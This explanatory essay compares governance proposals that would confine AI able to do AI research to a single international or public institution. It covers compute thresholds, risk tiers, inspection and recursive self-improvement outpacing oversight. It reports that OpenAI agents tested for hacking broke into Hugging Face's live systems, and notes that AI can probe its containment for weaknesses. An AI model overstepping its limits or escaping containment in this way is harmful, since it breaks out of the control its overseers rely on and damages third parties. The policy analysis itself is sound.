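# Confining AI that can do AI research to designated international or public institutions

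## Why some proposals would let only one institution run AI that does AI research

Since 2023, a handful of writers on AI governance have proposed giving one public or international body a legal monopoly on running research-capable AI systems. These systems can carry out substantial parts of AI research, such as designing, running and interpreting machine-learning experiments. Companies and states would lose the right to run them. That body, the sanctioned institution, would have to use them for alignment research, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

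AI that does AI research might speed up progress until people can no longer oversee it, but it might also help work out how to make advanced AI safe. A complete ban would address the risk but give up the help with safety, so some proposals would let only one institution run such AI.

### What it means for an AI to do AI research

In everyday AI research, someone trains a new model or alters an existing one, tests it, and tries to explain the results. The research institute Epoch AI divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the study, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same six phases to sort the work of the company's own AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps).

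An AI can be good at some of these phases and poor at others, so "doing AI research" is a matter of degree. Epoch AI also grades this on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the grades that matter most at present. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

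Any law on such systems also has to distinguish training from inference. In training, computers adjust a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, until its outputs improve. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips. Inference means running the finished model, which anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do. An AI system doing research is running inference, although many of the experiments it launches are training runs. A law that limits only new training would therefore still allow every existing model to be used for research.

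### The worry: progress faster than oversight

These proposals respond to the fear that AI could speed up its own development. If a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, the next model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. Luisa Rodriguez explains this loop, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* She adds that each round leaves people less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think the loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years of its start.

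The acceleration from automating AI research might also slow down. OpenAI points out that as automation spreads, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that computing power limits the number of experiments anyway. Anthropic has already met a similar bottleneck: its model Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This offers limited reassurance, because a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to automate the review, which is how humans check the AI's work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that it may be difficult to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" in advance, or to rule one out.

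### How far AI already does AI research

The best figures come from the developers themselves, which is a weakness, since outsiders can check few of them.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on inference at list prices. However, over the preceding six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing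 power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. On its prototype R&D Automation Index, Claude was at AL4, the level at which the AI "leads", for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. The steep rise is probably real, but the exact percentage is less certain.

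Neither set of figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, roughly the point at which AI assistance lets the company make two years of progress in one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. In September the company still found no sustained doubling of the pace.

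The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the company testing that judgement and ended up less sure of it. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, Rodriguez reports, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

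People still directed the work. METR found that AI sped it up mainly by assisting researchers, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Actual progress only doubled, which suggests that staff overestimated their productivity and perhaps also that bottlenecks held progress back. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new data came in, according to passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

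Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said the details could show other developers how to go faster.

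Anthropic then told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research. So the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI has probably begun at one developer at least, with people still involved, and it remains open whether they will lose control of it.

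### The hope: the same systems could work on alignment

A ban on research-capable AI would stop the loop of AI improving AI, if states could enforce it, but it would also remove what may be the strongest available help with alignment. Part of OpenAI's reason for automating research is that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Anthropic has run a first experiment with Claude agents in that role.

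Present methods offer no obvious way to build an AI that is good at alignment research but bad at capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, whatever their use. The two kinds of research draw on largely the same skills. To test a lie detector for language models, for example, a team writes a dataset of questions, trains a model to conceal something, runs the detector on the model's answers and looks for the cases it missed. A team that wants a model to write better code follows much the same steps with a different dataset and score, so an agent that can debug a training run for one team can do so for the other.

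Results from alignment research have also sped up the AI industry. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on human judgements of its behaviour, as a way of getting systems to do what people want. Developers later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn raw language models into chatbots that millions of people pay for.

Alignment research and capabilities research overlap only partly. Some alignment work is conceptual, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a system smarter than its examiners is honest, and skill at running experiments only partly carries over to it. METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, where a score tells the AI whether it has succeeded. Capabilities research has many such tasks, while some of the hardest questions in alignment have no agreed score. Research-capable AI may therefore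 help capabilities more than alignment, unless somebody deliberately directs it toward alignment.

Alignment research and capabilities research differ mostly in which questions are chosen and how the answers are used. Both choices belong to the deciding phase, where OpenAI's agents so far do the least. A regulator who examined only the AI system could not tell which kind of research it was doing, and would have to look at who runs the system, where, and for what purpose.

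### Three responses

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban such systems for everyone. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations, somewhat less than several 2025 models needed, and would restrict research on better algorithms. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers argue that because we don't yet know how to align AI much smarter than humans, nobody should build it until we do.

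The plan gives up useful capabilities, as its proponents acknowledge, and it leaves the alignment problem mainly to human researchers and today's tools. The agreement aims to stop progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. In late 2025, a cap on new training looked like a way to do that, but a year later already-trained models were leading a quarter of the research at one company, so a ban written now would also have to cover inference. Scher and colleagues do warn that advances in AI could make their scheme less effective.

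Some proposals would let developers keep running AI that can do AI research, within limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more specific rule on 30 November 2026. Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training each new frontier model before using that model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt.

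This approach keeps the people and the computing power where they already are. It also depends entirely on the boundary between safety work and capabilities work, which is blurry because the two share skills. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic draws this boundary for itself and that no outsider can audit the pause. This is a good objection, though outside evaluators with enough access could address part of it.

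Another problem with rules that apply to one model at a time is that a company can shift computing to its other models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. According to the company's figures, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% over the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so total computing for the experiments hardly changed.

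The best-known early proposal to confine such AI to one institution comes from an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who later that year took charge of the government taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute. He imagined "the Island", a highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, where experts would do all the work on what he called God-like AI. Governments would outlaw every other attempt to build it, and products could leave the Island only after they were proven safe. He cited CERN as a precedent, the European particle-physics laboratory where governments jointly fund costly research without a profit motive. Later writers developed the idea into designs for institutions, including the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).

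Interest in confinement has grown partly because, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents being tested for hacking skills broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a September essay, Amodei cited the break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development, according to a summary on the PyTorch Korea forum (2026).

Supporters of confinement argue that a developer that fears its rivals can't spend long checking a model or keep its best systems on work that earns nothing, while an institution with no lawful rival can do both. Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own account, about 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week in July, or about 12% of the part that AI carried out. One week at one company is weak evidence, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Still, an institution that reversed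 these proportions could do far more alignment research with the same computers. Supporters add that inspectors can watch one site more closely than a dozen competing companies.

Scher and colleagues reject plans for a joint global project because they think an international body would know no more than anyone else about how to align advanced AI, and ending the race would not change that. Defenders of such a project have to argue that there is a middle range of ability, in which an AI is strong enough to make real progress on alignment but weak enough for a careful institution to contain. If no such range exists, or if AI passes through it in a few weeks, the institution would itself be building dangerous AI, and a universal ban would be better. If the range is wide, and outside evaluators can hold companies to enforceable rules while AI passes through it, a monopoly may be unnecessary. Confinement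 is the right policy only if the truth lies between these two cases, and nobody has yet measured how much room there is between them.

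## How the main proposals differ

Plans to confine advanced AI to one institution can look alike and still treat AI that does research in opposite ways. One plan would outlaw running such a system anywhere else, while another would leave companies alone and set up a public competitor. Five questions bring out the differences:

- Is the mandate exclusive, so that the institution has a legal monopoly? A public laboratory without one is simply another developer.
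- Does the monopoly cover training alone, or running AI too? If it covers only training, companies can keep their existing models at work on research.
- May the institution build stronger AI, or may it only study alignment? An institution that does both has to decide, again and again, whether its safety work is good enough to let the building continue.
- Who owns it? The owner could be one government, a group of states, or a partnership between states and companies.
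- What ends the arrangement? A monopoly could lapse when researchers learn how to make advanced AI safe, or after a fixed term, or never.

### Most plans for a "CERN for AI" give nobody a monopoly

Many of these plans are named after CERN, but CERN itself has no legal monopoly on giant colliders, and any country that can afford one may build it.

The label now covers so many ideas that several organisations have tried to sort them. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, found no consistent view of what such a body would be for and identified five separate concepts. It proposes judging each with Porter's five forces, a business-school method for analysing a firm's rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. The method suits a laboratory that has to compete for staff and chips, but it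 fits a legal monopoly less well because the law would already have removed the rivals.

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some supporters want a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, while others want an international institute that tests models, more computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build leading models. Only the joint project would benefit much from a monopoly, and even that could run alongside private companies.

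European proposals for a "CERN for AI" can have aims very different from confinement. *CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, calls for computing infrastructure that would let Europe build its own leading models and support a cluster of start-ups. A laboratory with that purpose could hardly forbid start-ups to do AI research. Chatham House describes a different proposal under the same name, an international research coalition, and notes that no single global institution yet coordinates work on safer AI. The Science|Business commentary *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission has diluted the term, but it proposes a pan-European research centre to restore the continent's technological sovereignty, which wouldn't restrict research elsewhere either.

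Without a pause elsewhere, a new public laboratory might start two or three generations of models behind the leading companies, as some critics expect. It could still do useful safety research on weaker models, but the companies would keep racing, and the laboratory might become another competitor.

### Monopolies on training: MAGIC and GUARD

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is the clearest example of an exclusive mandate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or beats people at most work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), describes an institution that would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collective, with member states jointly supporting it and sharing what it produced.

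Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because auditing a finished model is too late if the model became dangerous during training. To intervene earlier, someone has to monitor training as it happens and have the power to abort it. They conclude that this requires one central facility and a worldwide moratorium on comparable work elsewhere. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 computing operations per training run, the same figure Scher and colleagues chose two years later for their ban. Narrow systems that read medical scans or detect fraud could continue as before.

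MAGIC would use its monopoly to develop advanced AI as well as to study alignment. Its staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model of 2023, and look for designs whose workings people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would first try to match existing abilities with a provably safe system. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If they couldn't prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. General-purpose AI that could automate a large part of the economy might follow.

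Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the safer designs they have in mind could not compete in an open market with ordinary "black-box" models, whose inner workings nobody understands, once those models get more computing power. A moratorium on rival projects removes that pressure, so the institution can choose a safer design even if it is slower or more expensive.

They concede that there is little empirical evidence yet for safer designs, so MAGIC might reach its first test and stay there for years. They think a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised group, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. MAGIC's safety research could also backfire. If its staff learned to get the same ability out of a smaller black box, anyone outside who obtained the technique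 could use it to make the largest existing models much stronger.

"Provably safe" is a very demanding standard, and an institution under pressure to deliver might lower it without saying so. The standard would no longer restrain development if managers began to approve larger models because testers had found no problems, even though the rules required a demonstration of safety.

MAGIC has a serious gap when applied to research-capable AI. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to be the only institution that does advanced AI research "beyond a defined capability level", which could in principle cover running such a system. But the moratorium they describe applies to training runs, and cloud-computing companies would have to block those above the threshold. Companies could therefore keep using their existing models for research, which matters a great deal now, though it hardly did in 2023.

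Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, later founded the campaign group ControlAI. Its 2024 plan, A Narrow Path, proposes a similar institution called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In the first of the plan's three phases, states would prohibit the most dangerous kinds of AI development to hold off superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the second, they would set up international bodies, including GUARD, which would have no lawful competitors. People would wait until the third phase to build AI that could transform society while remaining under human control.

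A Narrow Path goes beyond MAGIC by prohibiting the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. To exempt ordinary software, ControlAI limits the rule to "found systems", its term for systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. The rule still covers every large language model, since all of them are produced by optimisation. Critics have objected that the rule addresses few dangers that the rest of the plan misses, and that it would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to matter.

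The events of 2026 have weakened the first part of that objection, because research by existing models has become one of the main ways AI progress speeds up. But they have made the worry about unpopularity more serious, because a rule that would have had little effect on companies in 2024 would now take away a tool their research staff rely on every day.

### Risk tiers and a monopoly on running AI

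The clearest rule on running AI comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty on general aims, followed by separate protocols on particular problems. Their protocol on safety would place AI systems in four tiers according to the danger they pose to the whole world:

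1. AI that poses a negligible global risk would need no common international rules.
2. AI that poses a manageable risk would need a licence. National authorities could issue it under common standards, which might require outside safety evaluations and strong protection of the model's weights.
3. AI that poses a tolerable risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory, which alone could develop and run it.
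4. AI that poses an unacceptable risk would be off limits to everyone, including the laboratory, until better safeguards brought the risk down.

The third tier also covers running models, which MAGIC leaves out. Cass-Beggs and colleagues explain that this matters because training a model typically takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has trained one capable AI research assistant can run many copies at once, all working on the next model.

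A scientific commission would estimate how dangerous each type of system was. A political council would set the boundaries between tiers, and an agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance. The laboratory could build a third-tier system only if the agency recommended the project and the council authorised it, on the ground that the potential benefits to the world justified the risk. An adjudicator would settle disputes between states.

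This arrangement can expand or shrink as AI changes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe one future in which AI improves slowly and safety techniques work well. Few systems would then need to be in the laboratory, and national licensing would handle most of the rest. In another, AI advances quickly while nobody knows how to control it. Many of the strongest systems would then have to move into the laboratory, which would itself avoid training the most powerful models possible. The monopoly has no end date, but it could shrink to nothing if safety research succeeded. MAGIC has no comparable way to hand work back to other developers.

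The weak point is measuring risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare AI to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to stay below one in 10,000 per year, but they say methods for estimating AI risk are in their infancy. They recommend that regulators produce a reasonable range of estimates and act on the most cautious ones, which would also give developers a reason to improve the methods. This is sensible, but it is likely to cause constant argument about which estimates are reasonable. Companies would gain a great deal whenever a type of AI moved from the laboratory's tier to the licensed one, so moves made without new safety evidence would be a sign that lobbying was working.

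The tiers also don't mention research ability. A model that is very good at AI research but could neither help anyone make a weapon nor escape its operators' control might qualify for an ordinary licence if the commission judged it only on the harm it could do directly. It would belong in the laboratory only if the commission also counted the more dangerous models it could help build. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe this feedback loop when they discuss how fast AI may advance, so they would presumably want the commission to take it into account. Treaty negotiators should write that requirement into the definition.

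The laboratory would do safety research for the world, and it could also develop AI for medicine or other shared priorities.

CIGI returned to the idea of an international laboratory in *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), which compares it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and looks for operating rules in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. The paper also discusses how the laboratory could prevent leaks and how it should respond if its work revealed a threat to global security. Biosafety offers useful experience with containment, but AI systems, unlike viruses, can search their containment for weaknesses, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. Many countries also run Level 4 laboratories, so these laboratories provide no precedent for a monopoly.

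### Merging first, and perhaps excluding later

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks that a single project could come to dominate AI development without a legal monopoly at the start. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketches a civilian project that a small group of companies and countries would found and others would gradually join. Its work has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

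1. The members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They speed up safety research and agree on a plan for making AI more capable.
3. They pool their resources to take AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the AI.

The project would use research-capable AI differently at each step. In the second step, it would run automated safety researchers on a large scale, under human supervision. Companies that now compete would search for flaws in each other's models, and outside scientists could study the inner workings of the strongest systems without taking the weights away. In the third step, the project would start moving computing power from automated safety research to automated capabilities research, so the same AI would be working to produce its own successors.

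Nearly everything therefore depends on the decision to move from safety work to scaling. Brundage wants the members to agree beforehand on milestones and tests, and would ask governments and the public how much risk they accept. He asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the next level of ability. He calls scaling the most dangerous step if the project is careless, though he thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the present course. It would be an obvious warning sign if the project moved computing power away from safety research before passing its own tests.

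Brundage leaves open whether anyone else could lawfully compete, and relies mainly on a large lead. If most of the best engineers and chips belonged to one project, a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. The project could then slow down when its safety work fell behind. But Brundage admits that the strength of outside companies and countries would limit how long it could wait. MAGIC could in principle wait for decades, because the law would require everyone else to wait too.

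A lead may also fail to protect against some dangers. If danger depends on how AI systems compare with one another, a project that is far ahead can use its own AI to defend against weaker ones. But if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a new bioweapon, slower projects will eventually reach that level however far ahead the leader is. Brundage suspects that a few abilities are dangerous in this second way, and would counter them partly with ordinary defences, such as physical protection against biological threats.

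He suggests a practical way to start, which the monopoly plans mostly lack. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have signed. Nobody would have to risk a market position or national security all at once.

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Brundage grants that his project resembles that plan and might fail in the same way, but he points to two differences. Private companies developed today's AI, whereas a wartime military programme developed the bomb. The supply chain for AI chips is also highly concentrated, and chipmakers depend on a machine made by a single Dutch company, ASML. China is working hard to build its own supply chain, so the second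 difference may not last. Brundage also concedes that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy, and says that its founders should settle in advance how to wind it up.

Supporters of a merger disagree about when to bring in China. Brundage wants the United States to lead, with close allies and the main chip-producing countries involved early, but he warns against delaying the question of China for long. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) leaves China until the end. His partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would begin with a pilot, gradually increase its investment, absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the two countries to jointly back the world's best AI laboratory.

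An alliance of friendly states would be easier to form than a jointly owned institution, but until it reached an agreement with China, it would look to the Chinese government much like an attempt to win the AI race. Joint ownership would avoid that problem, but it would require two rivals to share a technology that each regards as decisive.

### Should a ban or inspectors come first?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt with no joint laboratory, because they doubt that such a laboratory would know how to align advanced AI. States would phase in the halt. The researchers present the full agreement as an end goal and do not expect states to adopt it immediately. They acknowledge that it would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse, though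 fewer in their view than the present course does. Inspections might also expose sensitive information.

Supporters of a joint institution can reply that their designs already include a halt. If MAGIC's staff cannot show that a system is safe, they stop building it, which leads to roughly the outcome Scher and colleagues want. CIGI's fourth tier has a similar effect.

That reply depends on the institution obeying its own rules. A laboratory that employs the world's best AI researchers, and whose members expect a share of the profits, would have a strong incentive to conclude that its next model is safe. A halt avoids this problem because no such laboratory would exist, but it gets harder to enforce as chips become cheaper and algorithms more efficient. MIRI's position is stronger if AI that is still safe to run could do very little alignment research.

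Some campaigners for AI "red lines", meaning binding international limits on the most dangerous AI, accept that international institutions are needed but regard the CERN idea as a distraction. They argue that the version governments might fund, a new laboratory that tries to catch up, would do little for safety. They would support a pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies, but they consider it unrealistic because they think the heads of those companies are too proud and competitive to merge. They want a treaty that sets red lines first, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes.

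They start from the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They also cite two precedents for acting before the details are settled. The European Union passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer came before the detailed controls of the Montreal Protocol. The nuclear example fits this pattern less well, since states founded the IAEA in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature only in 1968.

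Hausenloy and colleagues also cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that the world can phase out a dangerous technology. Manufacturers in that case had other chemicals to switch to, but nobody yet has a safe AI design that is as useful as the present ones. Supporters of a research institution can fairly argue that inspections will not produce such a design.

They also doubt that inspections alone can prevent a crisis. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the trouble over Iran's nuclear programme shows why an AI inspectorate would not be enough. A Lawfare analysis of how the IAEA and its chemical weapons equivalent responded to challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia concludes that anyone proposing an IAEA for AI has to account for the difficulties those bodies met. These cases count against relying on inspectors alone, but they count just as much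 against an exclusive laboratory, because its monopoly would also depend on detecting secret rivals.

Belfield has suggested creating both an international agency and a joint scientific project. According to *IAEA and CERN for AI*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a grant for his research, the agency would monitor large-scale computing, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import enough chips for computing on that scale. The joint project would centralise the training of the leading models.

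Starting with inspection seems the best answer to the dispute about which should come first. Inspectors can begin work before an exclusive laboratory exists, and any such laboratory will need them from its first day. Campaigners for red lines and supporters of confinement could therefore pursue the same treaty for several years before they had to disagree.

### The designs compared

The table compares the proposals on the five questions. It includes the European plan as an example of a laboratory without a monopoly.

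| Proposal | Exclusive? | Training or running? | May it build stronger AI? | Who owns it? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes | Mainly training, above a compute threshold | Yes, if its staff can prove safety | Member states, under a treaty | No end date |
| GUARD, by ControlAI | Yes | Training, plus a separate ban on AI that improves AI | Yes, in a later phase | Member states, under a treaty | No fixed end; the first phase aims at 20 years or more |
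| Joint laboratory, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Yes, for the third risk tier | Both | Yes, with the council's approval; never in the fourth tier | States that join the protocol | Shrinks if better safeguards lower the risks |
| Merged civilian project, by Brundage | Undecided | Both, by pooling resources | Yes, well beyond human level | A coalition of companies and countries | No set end; founders should plan how to wind it up |
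| Halt, by Scher and colleagues | No institution; the ban applies to everyone | Training, plus research on better algorithms | No | Nobody | Progress on alignment, possibly after decades |
| Red lines with inspectors | No | Whatever the treaty prohibits | No, it only inspects | States that join the treaty | No end date |
| European laboratory, by CFG | No | Neither | Yes | European public bodies | No monopoly to end |

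None of the proposals for a laboratory would permanently restrict research-capable AI to alignment research. All of them let the institution move on to more capable AI if things go well. A plan for strict confinement could combine parts of several proposals. CIGI's third tier includes a monopoly that covers running as well as training. In the second step of Brundage's plan, automated researchers study safety under human supervision. MAGIC requires building to stop when nobody can show that it is safe. The designers would still have to add a legal limit on the institution's purpose, so that moving on to capabilities research required a new decision by the member states.

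### Where governments and companies stand

The proposed European laboratory has the most political support, but it would not stop others from running AI that can do AI research. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has adopted the phrase "CERN for AI", and most of her allies on this issue want the laboratory to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology.

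The heads of the leading AI companies have spoken more about inspectors. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for an institution modelled on the IAEA, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for red lines with enforcement. Lawfare reports that Hassabis has also spoken in favour of a CERN for AI, so he, at least, does not see the two as alternatives. Such endorsements require little of the companies, and none of the three men has offered to hand his company's strongest models to an international body.

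Most of the exclusive plans would have little effect unless both the United States and China took part. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's government calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These talks fall far short of the shared laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, since neither country has to give up any research or open a data centre to the other. They do fit the gradual approach Brundage recommends, in which each side makes a small commitment and waits to see whether the other matches it.

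## Deciding what only the institution may run, and stopping others

A monopoly on research-capable AI needs a legal boundary, so that companies and governments can tell which of their work is still lawful. Most proposals define it by computing power, because inspectors can count chips. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Limits on computing power can work well against new training, but they do much less to stop people from running existing models, and AI does its research while it is running.

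### Limits on training

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two levels of computing power for MAGIC. Training runs above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would face audits and close monitoring by national authorities. Runs above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", would be illegal by default. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower their limit of 10^24 operations over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

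Scher and colleagues set their limits in more detail:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10^23, nobody may give further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^22, a developer must disclose its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

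They also limit the hardware that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, a hidden cluster of that size would need only 7.3 days to reach the monitored level of 10^22 operations, but it would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24, which is impractically long.

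The hardware limit works less well against further training of models that already exist. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks, so somebody could download a strong model and train it further, up to the prohibited level, on chips that no inspector has to see. This would break the agreement, since any run above 10^22 needs approval, but the hardware limit wouldn't prevent it.

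A fixed threshold also gets weaker with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used less than that, 5.8 × 10^24, to train its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better algorithms. Continued improvement in models trained just below a fixed threshold shows that the threshold is failing.

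Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that rules of this kind prohibit too much. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* would give an international project a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at automating machine-learning research or chip design, or at producing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for forecasting, policy advice or negotiating agreements.

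Forethought singles out AI research because it expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that research, leaving people little time to respond to other dangers. It wants to keep the helpful kinds of AI available because they might help people cope with rapid change. A narrow monopoly might also meet less resistance from companies and would give countries outside the project less reason to race.

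Governments could implement Forethought's rule in two ways. They could require a licence for every very large training run, and grant one only to trusted developers that accept oversight and agree not to make their AI meaningfully better at automating AI research. Or they could let anyone train, but make it a crime to produce a very large model that is meaningfully better at automating AI research. Forethought considers licences more restrictive and the criminal rule riskier. Few companies can afford such runs, so under either approach the project could test each model at intervals during training and place its own supervisors inside the companies. Forethought compares breaking the rule to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can list every form of it.

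The proposal works only if developers can build a general model useful for most work but poor at AI research. That looks difficult, because a model that writes good software can usually write machine-learning software too. Forethought expects that companies could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, credit coding and agentic tasks with raising Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A ban on models good at machine-learning engineering would directly harm that business.

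The word "aimed" is another difficulty, because a developer can always claim to be aiming at better coding assistants. Test results would be stronger evidence than a stated purpose. Forethought itself warns that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning often takes so little computing power that it could be done on the clusters left unmonitored in Scher and colleagues' scheme.

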